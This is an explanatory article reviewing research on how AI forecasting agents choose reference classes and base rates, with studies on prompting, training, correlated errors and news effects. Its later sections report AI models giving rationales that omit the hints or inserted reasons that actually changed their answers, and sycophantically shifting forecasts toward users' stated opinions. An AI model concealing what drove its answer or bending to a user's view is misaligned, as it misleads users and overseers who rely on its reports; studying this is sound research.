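*Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2014) tested analogies on two government schemes with few precedents, one subsidising laptops for students and the other teaching parents about internet safety. Twenty experts forecast the results unaided, while another twenty first recalled and rated analogies. The second group recalled about one analogy per scheme on average. They made the final forecasts themselves, without a rule like Green and Armstrong's.

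Analogies reduced the average percentage error from 95 to 87, but made the forecasts worse on two of the five questions. The average fell only because of one question, about how many weeks it would take for half the students to join. Without it, the average error would have been higher with analogies (72) than without them (65).

A group of five experts who discussed their analogies with each other did much better, with an average error of 43. Together they recalled three analogies for one scheme and four for the other. But all five were highly experienced, and there was only one such group, so it's unclear whether the improvement came from more analogies, better experts or the discussion.

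## How AI forecasters find and use base rates

Experts who forecast from analogies can use only the cases they remember. An AI forecaster can search for others, and some current systems instruct it to start from a base rate. The instructions don't specify which past cases to count, so the model chooses them.

### One question, step by step

Nigeria's university lecturers' union, ASUU, began a two-week warning strike on 13 October 2025. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) asked AI forecasters whether the union would declare a new nationwide strike, lasting at least a week, between 15 October and the end of the year. The warning strike didn't count because it had started two days before that period.

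In September 2026, Ye, Wang and colleagues published a full set of instructions for AI forecasters in *Forecast-Dojo*, a test environment that combines past Polymarket questions with 18.8 million dated news articles. The strike question is a good way to see what their instructions leave open, although they didn't use it themselves.

The instructions require the agent to begin with the outside view, establishing the base rate "for the relevant reference class" and anchoring on it before considering the specifics. They don't explain how to recognise the relevant class, so this is the first choice the model makes unaided. It could look at how often ASUU goes on strike, or at what happened after its earlier warning strikes. This step comes before evidence gathering, so the first anchor may come from the model's memory.

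The agent then searches the archive, reads articles and can run Python code. Its instructions include advice to start with "the most distinctive, decisive clue rather than the most generic". That is good advice for finding the union's latest statement, but past strikes are generic evidence, and the agent has no instruction to list them all. It also chooses its search terms without guidance, and a search for earlier warning strikes will tend to miss strikes that began without a warning.

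For the count, the agent gets the same steady-rate formula as in the missile example. If ASUU had called five strikes of the right kind in the past ten years, the formula would give 10% for the 78-day window (0.21 years). If four of the last six warning strikes had led to a longer strike, that share would be 67%. Both counts are invented. The agent has to decide which events to count and how far back to go. The archive begins in March 2025, so the agent can find earlier strikes only in later articles that mention them. The instructions sensibly tell it to skip the calculation if it would have to make up the inputs.

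The agent should then move away from the base rate "only as far as the evidence justifies", so its forecast still depends on the base rate it started from. An agent that considers both classes must decide how to weight them, again without guidance.

Ye and colleagues ran each agent four times per question and date but scored the runs separately. Other systems combine their runs. The Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, which Murphy (2026) presents in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, makes five runs and averages their log odds. If one run on the strike question produced a forecast of 10% and another 67%, averaging the two this way would give 32%. A user who saw only the 32% couldn't tell that the runs had disagreed about which strikes to count.

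The North Korean missile question required seven choices. The Forecast-Dojo instructions give a formula for one and general advice about another, the adjustment, but leave the model to choose the kind of case, the boundary, the time window, the unit and the weights. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) trained a model on the same sequence of searching, reading and computing. Their training rewards accurate probabilities and correctly formatted output, so the model never gets separate feedback on its choice of past cases.

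The agent that forecast the strike for Liptay and colleagues ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its instructions were much shorter and didn't mention base rates. It gave a probability of 72%, and 75% on a second run. ASUU suspended the warning strike on 22 October and signed an agreement with the government in December, so the answer was no, and averaging the two runs would not have helped.

### Asking a model for a base rate

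*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this kind of instruction improves accuracy. The study used 38 prompts. The control prompt asked only for a probability, and the other 37 each added or changed something. Four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B) answered the same 100 ForecastBench questions with every prompt. They had no search tools, so any base rate had to come from memory.

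| What the prompt asked for | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| In how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 |
| The historical frequency of similar events, then an adjustment | −0.011 |
| Several reference classes, weighted by how informative they are | −0.004 |
| How a similar past event unfolded | −0.002 |
| Bayesian reasoning: a prior, then an update for each piece of information | +0.030 |

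None of the four improvements was statistically significant after correction for the number of prompts, but the harm from the Bayesian prompt was. In a simpler test, also planned in advance, the first two prompts did significantly better than the control. That test deserves less weight because it treated four models' answers to the same question as independent evidence.

The frequency prompt came closer to significance than the paper suggests. Its z-score of −2.56 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01, and correcting once for 37 tests raises that to 0.128. The paper lists 0.128 as the uncorrected value and 0.774 as the corrected one, so the researchers seem to have applied the correction twice. The result isn't significant whether the correction is applied once or twice. The prompt's estimated benefit of 0.014 is about 6% of the models' average Brier score, which is at the low end of the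 improvements that the Good Judgment Project's training produced in people. The study was too small to rule out a real benefit of that size.

The Bayesian prompt also told models to start from historical data, so its failure isn't simply evidence against using base rates. It produced the most extreme forecasts of any prompt, on average 20 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13 for the control. The models probably moved too far with each update. This hurts their accuracy because, with a Brier score of about 0.21, their forecasts are only a little better than always saying 50%.

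In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues tested 18 longer prompts on the same questions and added two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini. Some prompts combined promising ideas from the first study, and others came from earlier papers or companies' automatic prompt-writing tools. None improved accuracy significantly in either analysis. Asking for both a base rate and a frequency reduced the average forecast to 38%, lower than any model's overall average, but lowered the Brier score by only 0.004. A prompt written by superforecasters, which asked the model to estimate odds under different conditions, worsened the score by 0.023.

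All six models are now old, and none could look anything up. In April 2026, Liptay and colleagues used newer models to compare a simple prompt with a longer one containing forecasting tips. Gemini 3.1 Pro, working from research summaries prepared by another system, improved from 0.141 with the simple prompt to 0.129 with the longer one. Opus 4.6 did its own research and scored 0.131 with both. The study tested the tips together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of asking for a base rate, but it suggests that such advice matters less to an agent that can do its own research.

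### Giving a model a base rate

Murphy's tests of the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, also from April 2026, come closer to isolating that effect. After each search, the system rewrites a short summary of its beliefs that includes a probability, the main evidence on each side and the open questions. Murphy removed or changed one part of the system at a time and measured the effect on 400 ForecastBench questions, using the benchmark's accuracy index, 100 × (1 − √Brier), where higher is better.

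| Change to the system | Effect on the index |
|---|---|
| No web search and no data tools | −5.6 |
| No web search | −4.6 |
| All searches at once instead of one after another | −3.8 |
| No running summary of beliefs | −3.0 |
| A weaker model, Gemini 3 Flash | −2.3 |
| No data tools | −0.4 (not significant) |

In a separate comparison, using one run instead of five lowered the index by 1.2.

Murphy also supplied the model with a base rate for ForecastBench's dataset questions, which come from time series. This was the frequency for all questions of the same type from the same source. It made almost no difference to the full system, but it lowered the index of a version without search or tools from 59.8 to 51.9 on these questions. The base rate alone scored 58.3, so that version would have scored higher if it had either ignored the base rate or submitted it as its forecast.

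The problem was probably that the class was too broad. A rate for all share price questions contains little information about a particular share, and a model without tools had no way to check whether it applied. Removing the data tools, which fetch the history of the particular series, made the full system 2.8 points worse on the same questions. That history was evidently more useful than a frequency from a broad class. On questions from prediction markets, however, the system did 2.0 points better without the data tools, so more historical data doesn't always help.

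### What training on outcomes changes

A developer can also train a model on the outcomes of past questions and let it learn whether base rates help. Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) did this in *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning*. Each question asked whether an index of supply disruptions for a country or product would jump by more than one standard deviation in the following month. The model, GPT-OSS-120B, received recent news and the current index. During training it forecast 4,972 questions, and the researchers rewarded it for giving a high probability to the actual outcome, without ever telling it to use base rates.

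They tested it on 452 later questions. They compared it with untrained models and with a constant forecast of 14.9%, the share of training questions on which a jump occurred.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Trained GPT-OSS-120B | 0.079 |
| Constant forecast of 14.9% | 0.095 |
| Untrained GPT-5 | 0.120 |
| Untrained GPT-OSS-120B | 0.143 |

Both untrained models would have done better by ignoring the news and forecasting the historical rate every time. The trained model did better than that, and it would also have beaten a forecaster who knew that jumps would occur on 10.4% of the test questions, since forecasting 10.4% every time scores 0.104 × 0.896 = 0.093. It must therefore have learned to tell riskier months from safer ones, as well as how common jumps are.

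Another language model checked the written reasoning for six habits. The share of answers that anchored on a base rate rose from 9% before training to 50% after, and the share that used an explicit forecasting model, such as assuming a trend will continue, rose from 25% to 96%. Turtel and colleagues caution that these figures measure whether a habit is present, not whether the model applied it correctly. The definition of a base rate was also loose enough that calling something a "rare event" could qualify. The trained model reasoned in more steps too, which gave it more chances to mention a base rate.

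Their example, about trade in residues and waste, shows that a model can mention a base rate without counting past cases. Before training, the model guessed 20% without giving a baseline. After training, it calculated that a jump has a 16% chance if monthly changes follow a bell curve centred on zero, and a 35% chance if the curve is centred on last month's rise. It settled on 30%. The model didn't get the 16% or the 35% by counting earlier jumps, and the 19-point difference between them came from where it centred the curve.

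*ALPHABET* separates two skills that training might improve: finding evidence and turning it into a probability. Ye and colleagues saved the articles that their model retrieved before and after training, then had both versions forecast from each set. On a scale from 0 to 2, the trained version scored about 0.06 better than the untrained version when both used the same articles. Using the articles retrieved after training instead of those retrieved before improved scores by a further 0.011 to 0.016, including the scores of two outside models.

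The trained version also scored better than the untrained version with no articles at all (0.765 against 0.801, where lower is better). Giving every option the same probability scored 0.771, which is only slightly worse than the trained version and better than the untrained one. The simplest explanation is that training made the model less overconfident when it had no useful information, not that it taught the model useful base rates.

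Training can also push a model's probabilities away from the true frequencies. In a common method called GRPO, the model forecasts the same question several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. The standard version divides the difference between each attempt's score and the average by the spread of scores in the group. Ye and colleagues prove that this division can change the probability the model learns to report. By their formula, if the attempts cluster around a true chance of 10% on a yes-or-no question, the model is trained toward reporting about 1%. In their experiments, models trained with the division became overconfident but picked the right outcome about as often as those trained without it, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

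### What separated a better forecaster

Liptay and colleagues also investigated why some AI forecasters do better than others. Their benchmark, Bench to the Future 2, has 1,417 questions from late 2025 and saved copies of millions of web pages, so agents can research each question without seeing the outcome. They built a forecaster that scored 0.119, compared with 0.130 for the Opus 4.6 agent on the same questions. They list several ways to improve accuracy, including averaging several runs, recalibrating and correcting biases in the rationales.

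They then had Gemini 3.1 Pro rank the ten CHAMPS KNOW principles by their prominence in each rationale. The table gives the share of rationales in which each principle ranked in the top three.

| Principle | Better forecaster | Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 39% | 34% | 37% | 24% |
| Considering how the forecast could turn out wrong | 38% | 10% | 4% | 7% |
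| Other perspectives | 20% | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Wildcards | 3% | 1% | 1% | 0.3% |

The better forecaster stood out for examining its own blind spots, but it gave comparison classes only slightly more prominence than the Opus and Gemini agents did. Part of the difference may be due to layout, because Liptay and colleagues gave its rationales a fixed structure and let the other agents write freely. The prominence ranking also doesn't measure whether the classes were well chosen.

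Expert human forecasters then reviewed 130 questions on which the Opus agent had done badly, either outright or compared with the better forecaster. They found significant reasoning errors on 24. The most important errors were misjudging whether political and business leaders would do what they said, misunderstanding those leaders' incentives, and misreading how institutions work.

The experts did not report wrong reference classes as a category of error. The closest category was extrapolating too strictly from a base rate after something had disrupted the process behind it. But some of the other errors also look like poor choices of past cases. The Opus agent gave a Brazilian bill on the circular economy a 30% chance of passing the lower house, largely because the house had repeatedly scheduled votes on it and never held one. Brazil was about to host the COP30 climate summit, so the government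 had a new reason to want the law, and the house approved it on 29 October. The experts put the mistake down to incentives, but one could also say that the agent should have looked at bills that governments wanted to show off at a summit.

In the similar case of the strike, the experts concluded that the Opus agent had mistaken the union president's threats for a commitment. The better forecaster, which gave 30%, had noticed that ASUU usually allows the government several weeks after it suspends a warning strike. Both used the union's history to judge whether ASUU would escalate, but only the better forecaster also considered how long it waits. The wait mattered a great deal because the forecast window was only eleven weeks.

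The review could also have missed some poor choices of reference class. Liptay and colleagues kept an error only if a second run repeated it, which would have excluded a poor class that the agent picked in just one run. The experts also didn't review questions on which the agent had scored well, where a poor class might have given a good answer by luck.

### When the count itself is wrong

Even a well-chosen class gives a bad base rate if the agent miscounts it or never counts it. In the strike forecast, the Opus agent wrote that "in most recent cycles, warning strikes have been followed by indefinite strikes". All ten of its searches were about the current dispute, and it never counted earlier strikes. The claim may be true, and the agent may have picked it up from an article or remembered it from training, but a reader of the rationale couldn't tell and would have no number to check.

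An agent that does search may still find an incomplete list of past cases. *Forecast-Dojo* keeps only English-language articles from a 15-month period, so an agent asked about a rare event has few past cases to find. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) calls this a main problem with fixed archives, because agents can't find relevant evidence that the benchmark's creators didn't collect. Live systems can search the open web, so this problem limits them less.

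Agents also differ in how much evidence they find in the same archive. Ye and colleagues had 12 models keep notebooks of dated evidence as each event unfolded. The most thorough model recorded new evidence at nearly five times the rate of the least thorough, after adjusting for how much the other models had found. Models that recorded more also improved more between their first and last forecasts (a correlation of 0.74). The notebooks tracked new developments, not past cases, but a model that misses this much recent news will probably also miss some cases when it lists past strikes.

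AI forecasters may also favor well-documented cases over uneventful ones. The only earlier strike the Opus agent named was the one in 2022, which lasted about eight months. Warning strikes that ended quietly would have been just as relevant, but they get less news coverage. This is only one forecast, and none of these studies compared an agent's list of past cases with a complete list, so they can't show how often this happens.

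The benchmarks are weighted towards well-documented events. *Forecast-Dojo* dropped questions with too little trading from its evaluation set, then had a language model check whether the archive contained enough evidence for an informed forecast. That check, together with one for leaked answers, removed 148 of the remaining 378 questions. This is reasonable for a test of how agents use evidence, but the scores are weak evidence of how well agents count past cases when the events received hardly any coverage.

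## Errors that AI forecasters share and pass to their users

If one AI forecaster chooses a misleading reference class, a user can reduce the error by averaging its forecast with those of other systems, but only if those systems make different mistakes. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may all produce the same few analogies. Several studies have found that AI systems make similar errors, but none has shown that shared analogies are the reason.

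### Correlated errors

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 resolved Metaculus questions to three models from different companies: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The correlation between each pair of models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. Spiro estimates that consulting all three is worth about as much as consulting 1.3 independent forecasters. One possible cause, Spiro suggests, is that the models learned the same narratives and base rates from overlapping training data.

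Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If two forecasters say 20% and the event happens, both have an error of −0.8, even if 20% was the right forecast and they reached it by different reasoning. Forecasters who miss the same surprises therefore have correlated errors, even if they used different past cases.

This effect can be very large. Suppose every event in a set has a true chance of 20%, and two forecasters know this, but each adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The outcomes add the same random term to both forecasters' errors, with a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The noise adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the variance of each forecaster's errors. The correlation is the shared variance divided by the total, or 0.16/0.17 ≈ 0.94. The two forecasters' errors are therefore more strongly correlated than those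 of Spiro's models, even though the forecasters share no mistake.

Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people from an earlier study. But two good human forecasters would also have highly correlated errors on these Metaculus questions, for the same reason. A fair comparison would score people and models on the same questions with the same measure.

The Metaculus community's forecasts give a rough idea of how much of the correlation comes from surprises. The community's Brier score was 0.084, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models. The models' scores and correlations imply that the errors of a typical pair had a covariance of about 0.125. If the community was well calibrated and knew everything the models knew, events that surprised everyone account for about 0.084 of that, or two-thirds. Without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training,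 the share is a little over half. The rest could come from news that only the community had, or from mistakes that the models shared.

The models' average errors are a better sign of a common mistake than the correlation. All three models overestimated the chance of "Yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The correlation doesn't reflect this, because its formula subtracts each model's average error. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports that language models making live trading calls shared a bullish error. But a general tendency to expect things to happen could explain both results, even if the models shared no analogy.

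### What would isolate shared analogies

Questions with several wrong answers can show whether two models that were both wrong made the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this with multiple-choice exam questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. That baseline is too low, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others to anyone taking the exam. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. Yes-or-no forecasts can't provide this kind of evidence because each has only one wrong answer.

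Another approach is to compare forecasts with each other instead of with the outcome, which removes the effect of outcomes that surprised every forecaster. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) did this for 113 Metaculus questions. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 made very similar forecasts, while Grok 4 and a model trained for forecasting differed more. The researchers then looked for the best team of five forecasts. Removing Grok 4 lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points on a scale where a perfect forecaster scores 100, although Grok 4 ranked only third on its own. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. The sample was small and the researchers gave no margins of error, but a user who wants a second opinion should probably prefer a model that often disagrees with the first.

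Aitchison and colleagues note that similar forecasts don't prove similar reasoning. Their system also gathered the research in advance, so the models may have agreed because they read the same articles. The shared input was more obvious in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), where the prompt included market prices and most models' forecasts stayed close to them.

Missing news could also produce shared errors. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, tested 15 models without search tools and compared each one's forecasts with market prices from around the date its training data ended. On average, the models' Brier scores were still about twice the market's, so later news can't explain all their errors. The models might have lacked earlier information or judged it badly.

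There is indirect evidence that models draw on the same ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different models often give nearly the same answer to open-ended prompts. But *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) shows that answers to the same prompt tend to score as similar on the original study's measure even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas passed the similarity threshold. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some of the convergence may be real.

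To isolate the effect of shared analogies, researchers could give several models the same evidence and have each list its past cases before forecasting. They could then check whether models with similar lists make more similar forecasts, and replace some lists at random with other defensible classes. If shared analogies cause the agreement, forecasts should diverge when the lists differ. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) uses part of this design by comparing groups of identical and different models whose members receive either the same information or separate pieces. Li and colleagues (2024) used the other part in *Past Meets Present*, where they had models produce historical analogies for given events.

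### Growth that doesn't last

Some shared errors look like a poor choice of reference class. During an epidemic, for example, a forecaster who extrapolates from the last few weeks of case counts will predict more growth, while one who looks at how earlier epidemics ended will predict a peak.

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable models tend to extrapolate too far. The researchers simulated 50 epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until a public-health intervention brought them down. Models saw 60 steps of the growth phase as unlabelled numbers and forecast up to 210 steps ahead. Each forecast consisted of five points on a range, including a value that the model gave only a 10% chance of exceeding. The researchers scored the whole range and compared accuracy with each model's general capability. A negative correlation in the table means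 that more capable models did worse.

| Series | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Simulated linear growth with a similar crash | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases | −0.54 |
| US house prices, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Hyperinflation | −0.59 |
| Measles, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| Measles, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| Influenza | +0.14 (not significant) |

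The problem arises when growth accelerates and then breaks, because more capable models detect the acceleration and raise the top of their range to follow it. The linear series show that a crash alone doesn't cause it. Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series knowing that the trend had broken, so those results don't show how often models fail this way. The measles result is more informative because it covers almost every usable outbreak season in US states from 1928 to 1962. High upper estimates improved accuracy in the worst seasons but reduced it by more overall in the many ordinary ones.

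A model given only numbers has no way to identify earlier epidemics as relevant, so the researchers also tried naming the subject. More capable models then did better on COVID-19, and their disadvantage on measles shrank. On hyperinflation, naming the subject made no difference, even though models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 checks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that Brazil's "hyperinflation could also stabilize" but still followed the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high. It had evidently considered past cases of a different kind but given them almost no weight.

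Larger models do read some series more accurately than smaller ones. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) found that they were better at judging how strongly each value in a simple random series depended on the one before it. The process behind those series stayed the same, so recent history was the right guide. That study used models from the GPT-4 generation. The growth study used newer models, up to Opus 4.6, though later ones have since overtaken them.

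Yes-or-no questions can hide this failure. A forecaster who expects 20 million cases and one who expects 200 million will both say cases will almost certainly exceed one million. In a test based on a strategy game, Merrill and colleagues found that more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions (+0.45) but worse on long-range forecasts of the underlying quantities (−0.42). A client who chooses a model by its Brier score could therefore pick one that greatly overestimates how bad an epidemic might get.

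### When news changes the comparison

News can correct a forecast that relies too heavily on the past, but it can also draw attention away from a good reference class. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave four models 150 questions, first without news and then with up to ten excerpts from articles published before each question opened. The table shows the four models' average results for each topic.

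| Topic (25 questions each) | Correct without news | Correct with news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, falling from 64% to 62%. With only 25 questions per topic, some of the differences could be luck. The study's Brier scores are harder to trust. GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitics questions right without news but had a Brier score of 0.40, worse than always saying 50%. It may have reported its confidence in its answer instead of the probability of "Yes" needed for the scoring.

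The researchers describe three ways in which news caused models to make errors. The first is *recency bias*. Without news, a model correctly predicted that the S&P 500 share index would not be above 6,050 on 13 June 2025, on the basis that the index would fall back from a high. With news about record highs, it predicted that the index would be above 6,050.

Models also gave too much weight to rumours. One first predicted, correctly, that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June, based on precedent and the difficulty of changing policy. It reversed its forecast after reading headlines that called such a rise likely. The better basis for the forecast was how often governments carry out threatened increases by a given date.

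The third problem, *definition drift*, changed the reference class. One question was whether applications to MATS would open in March. Without news, a model interpreted MATS as an academic programme, based its forecast on earlier application rounds that had opened in March, and correctly predicted yes. With news, the search results were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, so the model based its forecast on when truck-show registration usually opens and predicted no. Any other system using the same search results could have made the same mistake.

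### What users take from an AI assistant

Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved toward the models' forecasts, but both could have been moving toward the truth. After adjusting for that, Spiro found that the community had moved about 2% of the way toward the models, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.36). The test had a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small. It also used models released after the period it examined, so it could detect the influence of earlier chatbots only if those chatbots had similar biases.

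Spiro suggests that models instead inherited these biases from human writing. Before ChatGPT, the community overestimated the chance of "Yes" on largely the same topics as the models (a correlation of 0.87). The comparison covers only five topics, so it is weak evidence, but if Spiro is right, people who ask an AI system for a second opinion may get an answer that shares their own bias.

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) gives more direct evidence of how an assistant affects its users. In this randomised trial, 991 people forecast six quantities, including a share index and the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea. One group used a GPT-4-Turbo assistant instructed to start from reference classes and base rates, and another used the same model instructed to neglect base rates and be overconfident. The control group used a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

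The table shows average errors, scaled so that questions are comparable. Lower is better.

| Measure | Control | Good assistant | Overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Individuals, without the bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Group medians, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Group medians, without the bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

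The good assistant reduced individual errors by 24% and the overconfident one by 28%, but the difference was not significant. One question, about the computing power of the bitcoin network, strongly affected this result, perhaps because many people confused that figure with bitcoin's price. Without that question, the reductions were 41% and 29%, and the good assistant was significantly better. The researchers decided to exclude the question only after seeing the data, so this second comparison is weaker evidence.

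Without the bitcoin question, the overconfident assistant still reduced individuals' average error but nearly doubled the error of the group medians (0.28 against 0.15). When the researchers asked that assistant for its own forecasts, all six were too high, one of them by 471%. The assistant may have prevented some wild guesses, which affect an average much more than a median, while pulling many people's forecasts in the same direction. Combining forecasts can't remove an error that most of them share. Schoenegger and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about crowds because the result reverses when the bitcoin question is included.

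The trial can't show how much the neglect of base rates mattered, because the same assistant was also overconfident. The trial also had no group without AI, and it took place in November 2023. Today's models forecast much better, but users may also trust them more readily. An earlier tool called Human Forest let forecasters define their own reference classes and helped them look up base rates in historical databases. According to Schoenegger and colleagues, its users outperformed statistical models.

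### How the question is put

Users can also influence the assistant, because language models often show *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with the user. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Wang and colleagues in which users' opinions could override a model's learned knowledge, whether or not the users claimed expertise. Opinions in the first person ("I think") had more influence than opinions attributed to someone else. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) describes experiments in which models were more sycophantic when users made statements than when they asked questions.

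A model can reasonably move its forecast some way toward a user's view, because the user may know something it doesn't. *BASIL* (2025) therefore compares the probabilities a model gives after hearing no opinion, a third party's opinion, or the user's opinion. If the user's opinion moves the probability more than the same opinion from a third party who knows at least as much, the extra movement is hard to justify as a response to evidence.

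Telling a model to avoid bias may not help. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three older models on problems designed to trigger judgment errors such as anchoring and the neglect of base rates. The triggers moved answers by about 3 to 8 percentage points on average, and instructions meant to correct the errors lowered accuracy.

These experiments measure changes in a model's answers and probabilities, but not in the past cases it offers. The closest evidence comes from Miao and colleagues, who found that agents with opposing beliefs explored different analyses of the same data. A direct test would ask two copies of a model about the late kitchen, one neutrally and the other with the statement "I'm sure the builder will finish on time." If the second copy cited the builder's record more often and the record for old houses less often, the user's opinion would have changed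 the reference class as well as the forecast.

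## Testing whether the stated reference class produced the forecast

Suppose the household asks an AI forecaster whether the kitchen will be ready on time. It gives a 78% chance, with a rationale that cites the builder's record of finishing eight of ten jobs on time. The model may have started from that record and adjusted it slightly, or it may have settled on a high number because the household sounded confident, then added the record because it fitted. Either process could produce the same text. Researchers call a rationale *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), an overview of the evidence, concludes that models' written reasoning is often a justification after the fact.

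Telling a model to start from a base rate doesn't guarantee that the base rate shapes the number. A user who gives a model the Forecast-Dojo instructions from Ye and colleagues, for example, can confirm only that the outside view comes first in the text. Checking the logic doesn't show whether the base rate affected the forecast, either. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) points out that a reader can catch unfaithful reasoning in mathematics by finding a step that doesn't follow, but a forecast has no single correct line of reasoning.

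### What models disclose about their answers

Most experiments on faithfulness plant a hint and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged its influence in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. Chen and colleagues had earlier found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These rates are rough, because three ways of classifying the same cases in Young's data gave results up to 13 percentage points apart.

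People who read a published forecast usually see only the model's final text, not the longer reasoning before it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the two for 10,506 answers that matched a misleading hint. Words related to the hint appeared only in the reasoning for 55% of these answers, in both the reasoning and the final text for 32%, and in neither for 12%. Young searched for keywords such as "professor" and "source", which a model can use without acknowledging that the hint influenced it. Some models would also have given the same wrong answer without the hint.

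Asking the model afterwards isn't reliable either. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Albert Einstein was almost always on that list, so the researchers inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning that gave a plausible reason to leave him out. Across 50 such lists, the share that kept the expected item fell from over 99% to between 7% and 44%, which shows that written reasoning can affect an answer. When asked why the item was missing, the three models gave the inserted reason in 14%, 35% and 71% of cases. When the inserted reason was extreme ("I hate human"), they gave it in 1% to 18%. These rates seem to include lists that had kept the item, which would make disclosure look rarer than it was.

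*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the household's problem because it tested models trained for forecasting. An 8-billion-parameter model read news articles, answered a question in a few words and gave a probability that the answer was right. The researchers then removed one article at a time and ran the model again. In 460 cases the probability moved by more than five points, and in 107 of those (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it would between two runs with the same articles. However, the probabilities were averages of only three runs, so some of the 460 shifts may have been chance, and a chance shift would leave the reasoning unchanged.

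The model disclosed its use of misleading articles much more often. When the researchers added a misleading article to each of 489 questions, the model followed and cited it in 81% of cases, and followed it without citing it in only 2.5%. A reader would therefore usually have seen where the bad evidence came from.

The researchers also made a larger model from the same family answer without any written reasoning. On 67% of questions in the main test set, it gave the same answer as when it reasoned first. Across the whole set, its confidence with and without reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.90. Reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 points. For most questions, the written argument didn't determine the answer. But it may still have correctly described the basis for the answer, since a model can take a base rate into account before it writes anything.

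These results apply only partly to reference classes. The hint experiments measure influences that the reasoning leaves out, such as a professor's opinion. They suggest that the household's confidence, or a market price, may have moved a forecast without appearing in the rationale. They don't measure the opposite failure, in which a rationale cites a base rate that had no effect. Results from planted hints also may not apply to ordinary questions. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a training method for more faithful explanations that gained 35 points on planted hints and only 2 on general benchmark questions.

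An auditor with access to a model's internal activity can also use it as evidence. Sarfati and colleagues trained a small classifier, called a probe, to estimate from that activity whether the model's answer was likely to be right. When they added or removed articles, changes in the probe's output had a correlation of 0.57 with changes in the forecast, compared with 0.22 for changes in the text when they removed articles. But the probe doesn't identify the past cases behind a forecast. Karvonen and colleagues tried three other tools for reading internal activity, and none helped an AI investigator predict which edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, so an auditor still has to make the edit and run the model again.

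### Repeating the forecast

The following tests check whether the stated reference class produced the forecast. Each test needs a saved copy of the evidence, so that only one thing changes at a time. Each also needs many runs, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, found that two answers from the same small model to the same prompt differed by 8 to 10 percentage points on average. If a forecaster varies that much, comparing averages of 30 runs instead of single runs reduces the typical difference due to chance to under 2 points.

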